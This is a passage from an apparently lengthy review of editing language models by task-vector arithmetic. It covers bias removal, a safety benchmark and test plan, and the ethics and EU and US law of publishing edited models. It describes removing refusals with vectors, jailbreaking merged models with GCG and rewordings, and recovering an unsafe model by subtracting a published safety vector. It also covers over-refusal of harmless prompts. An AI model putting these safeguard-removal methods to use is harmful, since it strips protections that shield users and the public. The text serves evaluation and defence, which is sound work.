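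The theorem also assumes that the coefficients add up to the number of groups. The experiments used the same λ for all seven groups, so this holds only when λ is 1. At the λ of 0.8 that the researchers chose for gender, the coefficients add up to 5.6 instead of 7. The mismatch is harmless because the proof doesn't depend on the assumption.

A slip in the algebra is more serious. The proof defines the balanced model as

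θ_balanced = θ_pre + (1/G) Σ τ_g

where G is the number of groups. Subtracting this from the edited model should leave λ_g − 1/G in front of each vector, but the proof has λ_g − 1. With the correct subtraction and seven groups, U is smallest when every λ is 1/7, or about 0.14, and it grows as λ rises towards 1. The experiment went the other way, with high disparity at a λ of 0.2 and lower disparity after that. Defining the balanced model as the one with every vector added in full would fix the algebra. The proof would then have to assume zero disparity in a model whose measured disparity was not zero.

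Even a correct bound of this kind would only limit how large the disparity could be. The disparity can rise while the bound falls, so the theory does not guarantee, as the slides claim, that scaling the vectors "monotonically controls" bias. The bound may also be too high to matter, since DPD can never exceed 1. With seven vectors of length 1, an L of 1 and a λ of 0.8, U is 2.8.

*FairMerging* takes a more promising approach. Its bound depends on how far merging moves the weights and how unevenly that movement affects the groups' errors. The second quantity allows for real differences between groups. The paper also reports that merging can widen the gaps between groups even when average accuracy stays competitive.

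### Subtracting a bias

An editor who already knows about a bias can try negation. Pote and Pradhan (2025), in *Unlearning Machine Learning Bias using Task Vector Arithmetic*, tried it on models that make predictions from tabular data. They used two datasets. One, COMPAS, is used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and predictions from it have disproportionately labelled Black defendants as high risk. The other is used to predict income, and models often underestimate what women can earn. For each dataset, they trained a model on all the data, fine-tuned a copy on a highly biased subset, and subtracted a multiple of the resulting change in weights from the original model.

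They found large improvements in fairness for a loss of 2% to 3% in accuracy. Fine-tuning on a low-bias subset and then moving the weights further in the same direction reduced accuracy more. The choice of subset matters a great deal in either case, because the vector will also include any other differences between the subset's rows and the rest of the data.

Pote and Pradhan use EOD to mean equal opportunity difference, which compares only true positive rates. It isn't comparable with equalized odds difference, which also counts false positives. They report the gap in false positive rates separately, because a false positive in COMPAS is a person labelled high risk who would not have reoffended. No edit can be expected to bring all such measures to zero, because earlier work, cited by Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, proved that several fairness measures can't all be satisfied when the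 true rates differ between groups.

Researchers have also used task arithmetic to reduce bias in language models, as in *Bias Vector* (Shirafuji, Takenaka and Taguchi, 2024). *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (2024) does this by fine-tuning a model on biased sentences and subtracting the resulting change in weights, and describes social bias as a harder target than toxicity. *An Empirical Survey of Model Merging Algorithms for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared merging methods for reducing bias. Three of them, including SLERP, consistently reduced bias while maintaining overall performance, but removing too much bias or choosing an unsuitable method could damage language ability. A model edited to reduce bias therefore needs the same audit as any other edited model, including tests of its language ability.

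### Why audits rarely identify a cause

Most benchmarks count correct answers, so they can't detect a change in inclination when neither answer is clearly wrong. The edited Qwen model followed its output format as reliably as the original but predicted a rise 7.4 points more often. An audit can detect this shift because it compares the pattern of decisions instead of grading each one. It also tests the published file, which may include changes the publisher never documented.

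The same feature makes causes hard to find, because the auditor has two finished files that may differ in many ways, and comparing their behaviour doesn't show which difference caused a change. The extra optimism could come from the loss of refusals, or from any disturbance of the weights of similar size. Ilharco and colleagues ruled out the second explanation for toxicity by adding random vectors of the same length, but Fafuła's audit has no such control. Editing the models at several strengths would show whether optimism grows as refusals disappear. Fafuła also suggests testing whether the direction linked to refusal inside the models overlaps with one that separates optimism from caution.

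The fairness results leave a similar question open. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues trained one vector per group, but they don't report a control in which they split the same texts at random into parts of equal size, trained a vector on each part and added those vectors. If random parts reduced disparity just as much, the benefit would come from splitting and merging rather than from the groups. Bravo-Bravo and colleagues ran a similar control on their speech model. The word error rate was 6.48% with correction vectors for randomly chosen pairs of groups and 5.13% with vectors for pairs chosen because the model served those groups badly, so the choice of groups mattered in that case.

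## How to measure whether an edited model is safe

Most of the safety scores so far came from static tests, in which the tester sends a fixed list of harmful requests and counts the harmful answers. A real attacker who gets a refusal will try something else. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues asked whether merged models that pass a static test also pass an adaptive one. Only some did, and the static scores didn't predict which ones.

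### SkillSafe-Bench

Ma and colleagues built a benchmark, SkillSafe-Bench, and tested 120 merged models on it. They started from three chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and paired each with two task vectors, one at a time. One vector came from harmless maths training and the other from a public model altered to remove refusals. They merged each pair using four methods at five strengths, from λ = 0.2 to λ = 1.

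The static test used 400 requests from HarmBench. The unedited Qwen model gave harmful answers to 20% of them and the unedited Llama model to 17%. With the maths vector added, the rates were 8% to 18% for Qwen and 6% to 8% for Llama, so both looked slightly safer. The refusal-removed vector raised the rates to as much as 61% for Qwen and 55% for Llama. Mistral's rate was 48% before editing, and either vector raised it. The four merging methods gave almost the same results, so the outcome depended on the vector and the model it was added to.

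The adaptive test used GCG, the automated search for text that makes a model comply, on 50 of the 400 requests. The table shows the share of those 50 that got a harmful answer when the maths vector was added at λ = 0.6.

| Model | Plain requests | With GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unedited | 24% | 48% |
| Qwen, maths added | 10% | 28% |
| Llama, unedited | 20% | 22% |
| Llama, maths added | 6% | 12% |
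| Mistral, unedited | 50% | 50% |
| Mistral, maths added | 64% | 54% |

The figures are imprecise because the test used only 50 requests. The 95% interval for the 28% rate runs from 17% to 42%. That Qwen model's rise is still unlikely to be chance, because GCG turned eight safe answers harmful and no harmful answers safe. When the search ran five times as long, Qwen's rate reached 40% and Llama's stayed at 12%.

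Another test gave a bigger contrast with much less computing. For each request, the tester tried the plain wording and five well-known rewordings, then kept the answer that looked least like a refusal. Qwen models with maths added gave harmful answers to 66% to 76% of requests, compared with 22% to 24% for Llama.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this template test is not fully adaptive, because the six versions never change. On one merged Qwen model, the plain request succeeded 14% of the time and three of the rewordings did no better, but the other two reached 62% and 74%. A static test that included either of those two would have exposed the weakness. Much of the problem was therefore that the original static test was too narrow, which is easy to fix.

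### Why the weakness comes from the base model

The template test also covered three more models. The table compares four models before and after the maths merge, again at λ = 0.6.

| Model | Plain, unedited | Plain, maths added | Reworded, unedited | Reworded, maths added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 10% | 76% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 14% | 54% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 2% | 64% | 60% |
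| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 16% | 14% |

Gemma had the best static score of all six models, but after the merge it gave harmful answers to 60% of the reworded requests. Neither Gemma nor the smaller Qwen model had done better before merging, so Ma and colleagues think the merged models mostly inherited this weakness from their base models. They had expected merging to weaken the deeper part of a model's safety training while leaving its refusals to plain requests intact.

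The larger Qwen model may be an exception. Its rate on reworded requests rose from 54% to 70%, a difference of eight requests out of 50, which could be chance. But its rate on plain requests also rose, by about 24 requests out of 400, which is less likely to be chance, so the maths merge probably weakened this model somewhat.

With GCG, the merged Gemma model gave harmful answers to only 4% of requests and the merged Phi-4 model to 32%, the reverse of their order under rewording (see the table). Ma and colleagues attribute Gemma's low figure to GCG failing to find an attack that worked, which is reasonable given how often rewording worked on that model. By the same reasoning, Phi-4's 14% on reworded requests is poor evidence that it is robust. An attack may fail only because it was the wrong one for that model, so it is safer to judge each model by its worst result.

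### Judging the answers

All these percentages depend on which answers are judged harmful. Ma and colleagues used two automatic judges, the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, and counted an attack as successful only if both classified the answer as harmful. They then labelled 100 answers by hand and found that the two-judge rule matched 84% of their labels.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here chance agreement works out at about 53%, so

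κ = (0.84 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.66

The HarmBench classifier alone scored 0.78 and Llama Guard 0.42. Requiring both to agree reduced false alarms but matched human judgement less well than the HarmBench classifier alone. The contrast between Qwen and Llama was about as large with only the HarmBench classifier, so Llama Guard did not cause it.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges performed much worse. It checked four judges, including both of these, against human labels on 6,642 answers that four models gave under five kinds of attack. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. But people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals that make up most of a normal test. The result therefore applies to hard cases and doesn't contradict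 a κ of 0.78 on a broader sample.

On some types of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong, which weakens the case for relying on two judges. The judges' accuracy also varied with the model and the attack, so a small measured difference between two edited models could easily come from the judge.

Refusals are much easier to score than harm. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two judges rate 21 models. The refusal rates they measured on harmless prompts correlated at 0.99, but the rates of harmful answers they measured correlated at only 0.36. One judge found harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B ten times as often as the other (1.12% and 0.11%).

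Copyright requests caused a different error in SkillSafe-Bench. Ma and colleagues found that most of the apparent safety improvement from adding maths to Qwen and Llama, which the maths training was not meant to produce, came from requests for copyrighted text. These made up 13 of the 50 requests in the adaptive test. The two judges flagged 21% of the answers to them, but HarmBench's own check, which compares an answer with the real text, flagged none. Leaving these requests out increased the average gap between Qwen's plain and GCG results from 17 to 25 points, so including them had hidden part of the weakness.

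They also reported maths scores beside the safety scores, because a broken model can look safe, as GPT-2 did after gradient ascent.

### SubSafe-Merge

Ma and colleagues also propose a way to remove the harmful part of a task vector before merging. They subtract the weights of a model with refusal removed from those of the original to get a safety vector. In each layer, they then find the few directions in which this vector is strongest. Deleting only the strongest direction from Qwen raised its rate of harmful answers from 20% to 64% but lowered its maths and general knowledge scores by only one point each, so these directions seem closely tied to refusal.

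SubSafe-Merge then deletes whatever part of the new task vector lies in S:

θ_new = θ + λP⊥τ

Here P⊥ is a projection that removes the directions in S and keeps everything else. When the new vector came from a refusal-removed model, the method reduced Qwen's rate of harmful answers from 46% to 18% on plain requests and from 54% to 36% with GCG attacks. Maths accuracy stayed at 80%. On reworded requests the rate was 76%, the same as for unedited Qwen, because the method can't repair a weakness already in the base model.

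This test was too easy. The refusal-removed vector and S came from the same removal recipe, so about 99% of the vector's squared length lay in S. SubSafe-Merge deleted nearly all of the vector and returned a model close to the original, which an editor could have kept by not merging. A vector that combined a useful skill with refusal removal would be a better test.

The method also misses other ways of removing refusals. One public model had lost its refusals through fine-tuning, and only 0.1% of its vector lay in S. Merging it into Qwen raised the rate of harmful answers from 20% to 47%, and SubSafe-Merge reduced the rate only to 45%. For a vector with 32% in S, SubSafe-Merge reduced the rate from 62% to 42%. Ma and colleagues accept that sending harmful requests to the donor model is a more sensitive check than measuring its overlap with S. An editor who can run the donor model should test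 it with harmful requests first.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose an edited model gives no harmful answers to 300 harmful requests. If its true failure rate is p and the requests are independent, it has a (1 − p)³⁰⁰ chance of such a clean result. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

Despite the perfect score, the true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests.

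A failure rate of up to 1% may be acceptable for rude replies, but not for usable help with a biological weapon. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would still pass the 300-request test about 74% of the time, and it would give about 1,000 harmful answers to a million such requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean results, and 0.01% takes 29,956. Other fields face the same difficulty, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 1993 paper on it.

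For the rarest harms, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger benchmarks. A relearning test is one example for an edited model, since a model that really lacks the knowledge can't output it, however someone words the request.

Real tests are usually weaker than the formula suggests, because many prompts are variations on one another. If 300 prompts come in groups of ten and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they are worth roughly

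300 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 158

independent prompts, and the upper limit rises to about 1.9%. The limit also applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Qwen's results on plain requests would not have revealed its failure rate on reworded ones.

Comparing two models takes more data than setting a limit for one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that an edit halved a 1% failure rate. Most of the edits described so far were tested on far fewer prompts, so those tests could detect only large changes.

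In an adaptive test, an expert who sends 100 messages, each depending on the last reply, has run one trial, so testers should count attempts rather than prompts. The evidence from a failed attempt depends on how often the same procedure succeeds against unsafe models and against acceptable ones. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If it breaks 85% of acceptable models instead, the odds fall by only a third. The tester therefore needs to try the procedure on a model known to be unsafe, and an obvious choice is a version of the same model with its refusals removed.

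### A test plan in order

Official guidance doesn't yet cover all of this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on a draft guide until March 31, 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out adversarial safety testing.

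This eight-step plan is based on the experiments. The computing times are for models of about 8 billion weights on one GPU, the kind of processor that runs most AI models.

1. Test the unedited model, and a copy edited with a random vector of the same length. The unedited model catches inherited weaknesses that a tester might otherwise blame on the edit. The random vector catches effects that any disturbance of that size would cause, as it did in the image experiments by Ilharco and colleagues. Making the copy takes little time, but each extra model needs its own round of tests.

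2. Try a range of λ values on one set of data, choose one, and report results on data that played no part in the choice. This catches lucky scores. Suppose five settings all have a true failure rate of 10%, and the editor tests each on a different set of 50 prompts. The best of the five will show a failure rate of about 5% on average. Each λ adds another short round of tests, and the developer has to set aside data for the final one.

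3. Run control tasks, including some closely related to the target, where theory predicts the most damage. They catch models that look safe only because they are broken, and lost skills, such as harm grading in the merges by Choudhary and colleagues. Standard testing programs are free, and a small set of tasks usually takes minutes to hours.

4. Run static safety tests, then adaptive ones. The static tests catch a plain loss of refusals and take minutes. Rewordings and adaptive attacks catch weaknesses that plain requests miss. GCG took Ma and colleagues about 3.5 minutes per request, so 50 requests took three hours and all 400 would have taken almost a day. A model's answers also vary from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts and recommends at least three answers to each. Labelling about 100 answers by hand, to check the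 automatic judge, would take a few hours.

5. Send harmless requests that sound dangerous. This catches a model that seems safe because it refuses too much. One Llama-2 model refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a computer program. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, refusals of harmless prompts had almost no correlation with harmful answers (−0.03), so neither rate can stand in for the other. One model, Airavata, refused 41% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark and still gave harmful answers to 12% of the harmful ones. A few hundred prompts take minutes, and automatic judges score refusals well.

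6. Compare results for different groups of people. This catches harm that an average hides. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts about Jewish people in one dataset, compared with 9% of all its harmless prompts. The main cost is finding enough labelled examples. With 60 prompts about a group and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is still about 5%.

7. If the edit was meant to remove a capability, run a relearning test. This catches knowledge that the edit has only hidden. The training run is short, but preparing separate material for training and testing takes longer. The ideal comparison, a model retrained without the unwanted content, is usually too expensive for a large model.

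8. Check the files and the prompt template that users will get. This catches differences that have nothing to do with the edit, like the faulty template in the stock prediction audit. Fafuła computed a digital fingerprint of every weight, settings and template file, which shows at once which files differ between two models. The check needs hardly any computing. It comes last because it concerns the files for release, but anyone testing somebody else's model should do it first.

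The label on a published model also needs checking. Ma and colleagues tested six public versions of Qwen2.5-7B that their makers called uncensored or abliterated. Five gave harmful answers to between 42% and 68% of requests. The sixth gave them to 21%, about the same as the original model. Fafuła caught this kind of mislabeling with just six sensitive questions.

### What a small developer could drop

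Suppose a small company adds a maths vector to an open-weight chat model for its own customers. It could drop the random vector, which helps explain why behaviour changed but isn't needed to decide whether the model is fit to use. It could also skip the relearning test, because the edit wasn't meant to remove anything. A company that publishes a model and says it lacks some dangerous knowledge has to keep that test, because the claim depends on it.

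GCG takes the most computing time of these tests, and a company can replace it with a fixed set of rewordings if the stakes are low. The rewordings found more weaknesses than GCG in Qwen and Gemma, and took much less time. But GCG did better on Phi-4, so skipping it carries some risk. If a model is widely used or has dangerous knowledge, GCG is worth the few hours of computing.

The group comparison can be brief for a model that tutors maths, but not for one that screens job applicants or moderates comments. Almost anyone has the resources to run the remaining steps, and SafeTune, the library from Seth and colleagues, includes sets of harmful requests and of harmless ones that sound alarming. If the company has time for only one comparison, it should test the model before and after the edit on the same harmful requests, both plain and reworded, and the same harmless ones.

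## Who may edit a model, and who answers for the result

Tests can show how an edited model behaves, but not whether anyone should have made the edit or who is responsible if the model does harm. Ethically, the answers depend mostly on what the edit does, but legally they often depend on how much computing the editor used, and weight arithmetic uses almost no computing.

### Publishing a harmful vector

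To remove a behaviour by subtraction, an editor usually has to train a model to show it first. The resulting vector works in both directions, which leads to an argument for caution:

1. Adding a task vector at full strength to the model it came from gives exactly the fine-tuned model.
2. Anyone who has the vector for a harmful trait, and the public original, can therefore have the harmful model.
3. Publishing a harmful model calls for care in proportion to the damage it could do.
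4. Publishing the vector calls for the same care.

The first premise follows from arithmetic. Adding the toxicity vector to GPT-2 Large gives back the model that produced toxic text 57% of the time. Subtracting a vector doesn't have exactly the opposite effect on behaviour from adding it, but that doesn't matter here because the weights are identical.

Keeping the vector private may not stop others from recovering it. If the original model is public and the editor publishes the cleaned one, anyone can subtract one from the other to get the vector multiplied by the scaling factor λ. In the toy model with four weights, subtracting half of the rudeness vector lowers weight 1 from 0.50 to 0.40. Doubling the difference of 0.10 gives the vector's entry, 0.20. Someone who doesn't know λ can try several values. An editor who publishes a fine-tuned model before and after adding a safety vector also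 reveals that vector, and subtracting it from the safe model produces the unsafe one. Rounding, or other edits made at the same time, would make the recovered vector less exact.

A critic could reply that most harmful vectors add nothing to what is already available, because a few hundred examples are enough to make a chat model unsafe and models with refusal removed are free to download. Secrecy would also stop other researchers from checking a repair. This is convincing for toxicity, and for refusal in models that already have uncensored versions, but much less so for a vector trained on scarce and dangerous material, such as restricted data about pathogens. Access to that data was the main obstacle, and the vector carries some of what the model learned from it, so the vector needs the same protection.

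Editors can sometimes make a model safer without needing a separate unsafe model, by averaging it with its safe original or strengthening its refusal direction. But despite its name, a published "safety vector" can also make a model less safe, since anyone can subtract it.

### The safety floor

Hu and colleagues defend blending a chat model with its base model on the grounds that the base is already public:

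1. Anyone can download the base model.
2. A blend of the two is at least as safe as the base model.
3. Publishing the blend therefore adds no new risk.

The second premise isn't quite true in their own results, where some blends scored a little worse than the base model. A larger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the premise is true, because harm depends on competence as well as willingness. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B followed 29.4% of instructions and solved 22.6% of a set of hard maths problems. A blend with λ = 0.8 followed 58.0% and solved 35.5%, but scored slightly worse than the base model on both safety tests.

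A blend of two models could be more dangerous than either parent, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a base model attempts every harmful request but gives a usable answer to only 10%. The chat model could give usable answers to 80% but refuses 95% of the time, so it helps with 4%. If a blend of the two attempts 60% and gives a usable answer to 70% of those, it helps with 42%, even though it refuses more often than the base model.

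Hu and colleagues could answer that anyone who wants the dangerous blend can make it, because the chat model is also public and blending doesn't require a GPU. This is a good answer for determined attackers, but a weaker excuse for publishing the blend, because many people who would misuse a ready-made model on impulse would never make one. The same argument would also excuse almost any edit to an open-weight model, including removing its refusals.

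A company that downloads a blend carrying the name of a well-known chat model will probably expect that model's safeguards. Without the blend, it would have used the chat model, so that is the fair comparison for accidental harm. Hu and colleagues partly accept this, and in their ethics statement they ask for "rigorous and comprehensive safety testing" of any blend before use. The safety floor is therefore a reasonable argument about skilled attackers but a poor one about everybody else, and it doesn't apply at all if the developer released only the chat version.

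### Whose standard an edit applies

Ilharco and colleagues write that a developer might want an image model to forget abilities such as recognising faces or reading personal information in pictures, either for ethical reasons or to comply with regulations.

Editing a model to stop it reading identity cards would weaken its reading in general. The edit might prevent it from copying a stranger's details, but might also stop a blind user from having it read a letter or a medicine label. Removing face recognition involves a similar trade-off, because the police can use it to track protesters and a family can use it to sort photographs. The editor decides whether the loss is worth it on behalf of everyone who uses that copy of the model.

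An editor who wants to reduce toxicity also has to decide what counts as toxic. Making the vector requires examples that people have labelled. The edit then moves the model away from whatever they labelled toxic, so their judgement affects every later user.

The GPT-2 experiment used Civil Comments, a dataset in which a comment's score is the share of raters who called it toxic. The toxicity vector came from comments scoring above 0.8, and the comparison model was trained on non-toxic comments, those scoring below 0.2. Neither set included the comments that divided the raters most. Detoxify, the program used to judge the results, was also trained on comments labelled by human raters. The experiment can show that the model moved towards the raters' standard, but it is unlikely to reveal a fault in that standard.

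Leaving a model unedited isn't neutral either, because the model reflects the standards of whoever wrote its training text. So the argument gives no reason to leave models alone, and a cutoff of 0.8 at least limits the examples to comments that more than four in five raters agreed were toxic. But raters can agree with each other and still disagree with the people affected. Most raters might call a comment toxic because it quotes a slur, when its author was complaining about being called that slur.

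The argument does support disclosure. An editor should report who labelled the examples and where the cutoffs were, and should test the result on the groups concerned, since an edit can help some and harm others. Editors have this duty even when users can choose another model, because a model can also affect people who didn't choose it, such as someone whose comment is deleted by a filter.

### When many people made the parts

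Ilharco and colleagues searched Hugging Face for models compatible with their own and found 427. They added each one's task vector to models fine-tuned for four text tasks and kept the best vector for each task. The average score rose from 78.1% to 78.6%. The people who made those 427 models could not have tested these combinations beforehand.

Philosophers call the difficulty of assigning blame in such cases the problem of many hands. An argument for placing most of it on the editor runs as follows:

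1. The behaviour of a merged model can depend on the work of several people.
2. Because task vectors interfere, none of them could have learned how the merged model behaves by testing their own.
3. The editor can test the merged model and can decide not to publish it.
4. Responsibility falls mainly on whoever had the best chance to discover the harm and prevent it.

An editor may be a hobbyist who knows very little about the models they use. Labels on published models can be wrong, as Ma and colleagues found with an "uncensored" model that behaved like the original, and someone could deliberately hide a harmful behaviour in a donor model. These are good reasons not to blame an editor for a defect that no reasonable test would have found, but they don't excuse skipping tests that take minutes.

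Responsibility has to be shared. Contributors should answer for what they claim about their own models, and a bank that uses a merged model to judge loans should be responsible for testing whether the model's decisions are fair. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), a contribution to the debate on an EU deepfake ban, similarly argues that open-source providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. That would protect a careful editor, but it would hardly protect someone who edits a model to remove its precautions.

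### When an editor becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the person or organisation that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name, even if the model is free. A model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible once somebody else modifies the model.

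Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most capable models). The Commission's one "indicative criterion" is that the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

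Weight arithmetic takes far fewer operations than training. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token.

| | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the original training | 2.4 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Training a task vector on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0002% |
| Adding the vector to the model | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | Less than a trillionth |

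The same edit could still meet the main test. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, adding a refusal-removed vector could triple Qwen's rate of harmful answers, which looks like a significant change. The Commission explains its criterion by saying it expects modifications large enough to meet it to change a model significantly. That is a reason to regulate large modifications, but it doesn't show that small ones are harmless.

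The guidelines could therefore be read as treating anyone who publishes a model with its refusals removed as a provider, at least if the original model posed a systemic risk. The European Commission probably won't go that far in practice, since its *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically above the one-third threshold. Neither document binds the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. In a separate set of answers, the Commission says its approach may change as the technology and the market do.

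When someone creates a model by combining weights, the guidelines count the computing used to train those weights towards the new model's cumulative total. They include no rule for merging two models that share the same pre-training. If the modification includes only the fine-tuning behind a task vector, the amount of computing is tiny. If it includes the donor model's whole training, nearly every merge would exceed the one-third threshold, and thousands of hobbyists would become providers. The first reading is more plausible because the Commission expects few current modifications to meet the criterion.

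An editor who did become the provider of an ordinary model would only have to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. Releasing the model under a free and open-source licence removes the documentation duty but not the other two. For a model with systemic risk, the editor would also have to notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model.

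Developers who edit their own models, by contrast, keep their existing duties, because the Commission treats every later version from the same large pre-training run as the same model. The Commission's guidelines justify placing risk duties on others who make large modifications partly on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects. This implies that a provider of an open-weight model with systemic risk should foresee easy and common modifications, such as refusal removal, and include them in its own risk assessment.

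Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those discussions fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

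### EU rules for finished systems

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, which are the finished products built around models, such as chatbots or loan-screening tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several of the rules for systems in July 2026. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the changes give organisations more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems but don't postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

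The rules for high-risk systems come closest to the ethical argument about many hands. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, becomes its provider. The original provider then no longer has a provider's responsibilities for that system. Under the amended text, it must still help the new provider by sharing documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and by giving access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying beforehand that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

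The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with the supplier of its model that sets out what information and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. A bank that built a credit-scoring system on a merged model from an anonymous uploader would probably struggle to comply.

The amendments also ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For the party that puts a system on the market, the ban applies if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation lists refusal training as a possible safeguard. Paul Weiss' *Next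 Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives December 2, 2026 as the date by which these practices had to stop.

The regulation doesn't specify whether subtracting a vector is a "significant technical modification". The subtraction takes seconds and little skill once someone has published the vector, but it changes weights throughout the model. If courts consider it significant, a developer who releases an image system with good refusals doesn't have to guard against this edit. Otherwise, the developer may need safeguards that survive it, and few exist for open weights. Either way, the ban covers anyone who offers an edited system for the purpose of making this material, because the first case depends on purpose alone.

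### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers frontier models, which it defines as general models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times as many as the 8-billion-weight model in the table took. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or "other material modifications" by the developer. Before releasing a substantially modified version of a frontier model, a frontier developer must publish a new transparency report. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also explain how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

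These rules apply to frontier developers, meaning people or companies that have used, or intend to use, that much computing to train a frontier model. Someone who downloads a frontier model and adds a vector to it hasn't trained one, so they would apparently have no duty under this law to report the edit, even if it made a safe model unsafe.

The original developer has more reason to consider such edits. Under the law, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or combine with other software, and catastrophic risk includes foreseeable risks from deployment. A large developer that releases frontier weights should therefore probably consider edits that take little compute when it assesses those risks, much as the EU guidelines imply.

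An older California law may matter more to editors. According to the bill's opening digest, developers have to post documentation about their training data before they make a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. The digest mentions no minimum size. If a weight edit counts as a substantial modification, an editor who downloaded someone else's task vector would have to describe data they may never have seen.

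New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A hobbyist or small company that edits models would fall below that threshold.

### Whether suppression counts as erasure

Ilharco and colleagues suggested forgetting as a way to comply with regulations, among other uses. The most relevant regulation is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which in some circumstances gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data. The GDPR doesn't specify what erasure means for data absorbed into a model's weights.

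The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, directly or through questions, is insignificant. The assessment has to include all the means that people are reasonably likely to use to extract the data.

By that standard, suppression looks inadequate for an open-weight model. Yang and colleagues recovered most of the celebrity facts they had removed by gradient ascent, and anyone with the weights could try the same. Subtraction looks even less adequate, since the model that Lee and colleagues edited could still reproduce most of what the edit was meant to remove. Suppression is easier to defend if the developer keeps the weights private and blocks attempts to extract the data. But the developer would still hold the data in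 recoverable form, so it is doubtful that suppression counts as erasure.

Under the AI Act guidelines, providers of models released before August 2, 2025 don't have to retrain them or make them unlearn material when that is impossible for past actions or would be disproportionately burdensome. The Commission states that the guidelines cover only the AI Act, so this gives no exemption from the GDPR, though developers could easily misread it as one.

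Subtraction also creates a privacy problem. To make the vector, the editor trains a model further on the data that someone wants erased. If the original model is public, anyone can compare it with the edited one, recover the vector and perhaps learn something about the data the edit was meant to protect.

Edits that correct bias raise a similar issue, because training a vector for each racial or religious group requires data that EU law treats as especially sensitive. The 2026 amendments allow developers and users of AI systems to process such data to find and correct serious bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. They have to delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The text doesn't mention task vectors trained on the data, but it would be prudent to delete those too.

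### Licences and records of ancestry

Model licences mostly require credit and very little information about an edit. Under Apache 2.0, which covers Qwen2.5-7B among others, anyone who distributes changed files must keep the original notices and state that they changed the files, but they don't have to describe the changes or say whether they tested the result. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires the name of a published derivative to begin with "Llama", which gives Meta credit but may also lead users to expect safeguards that an edit has removed.

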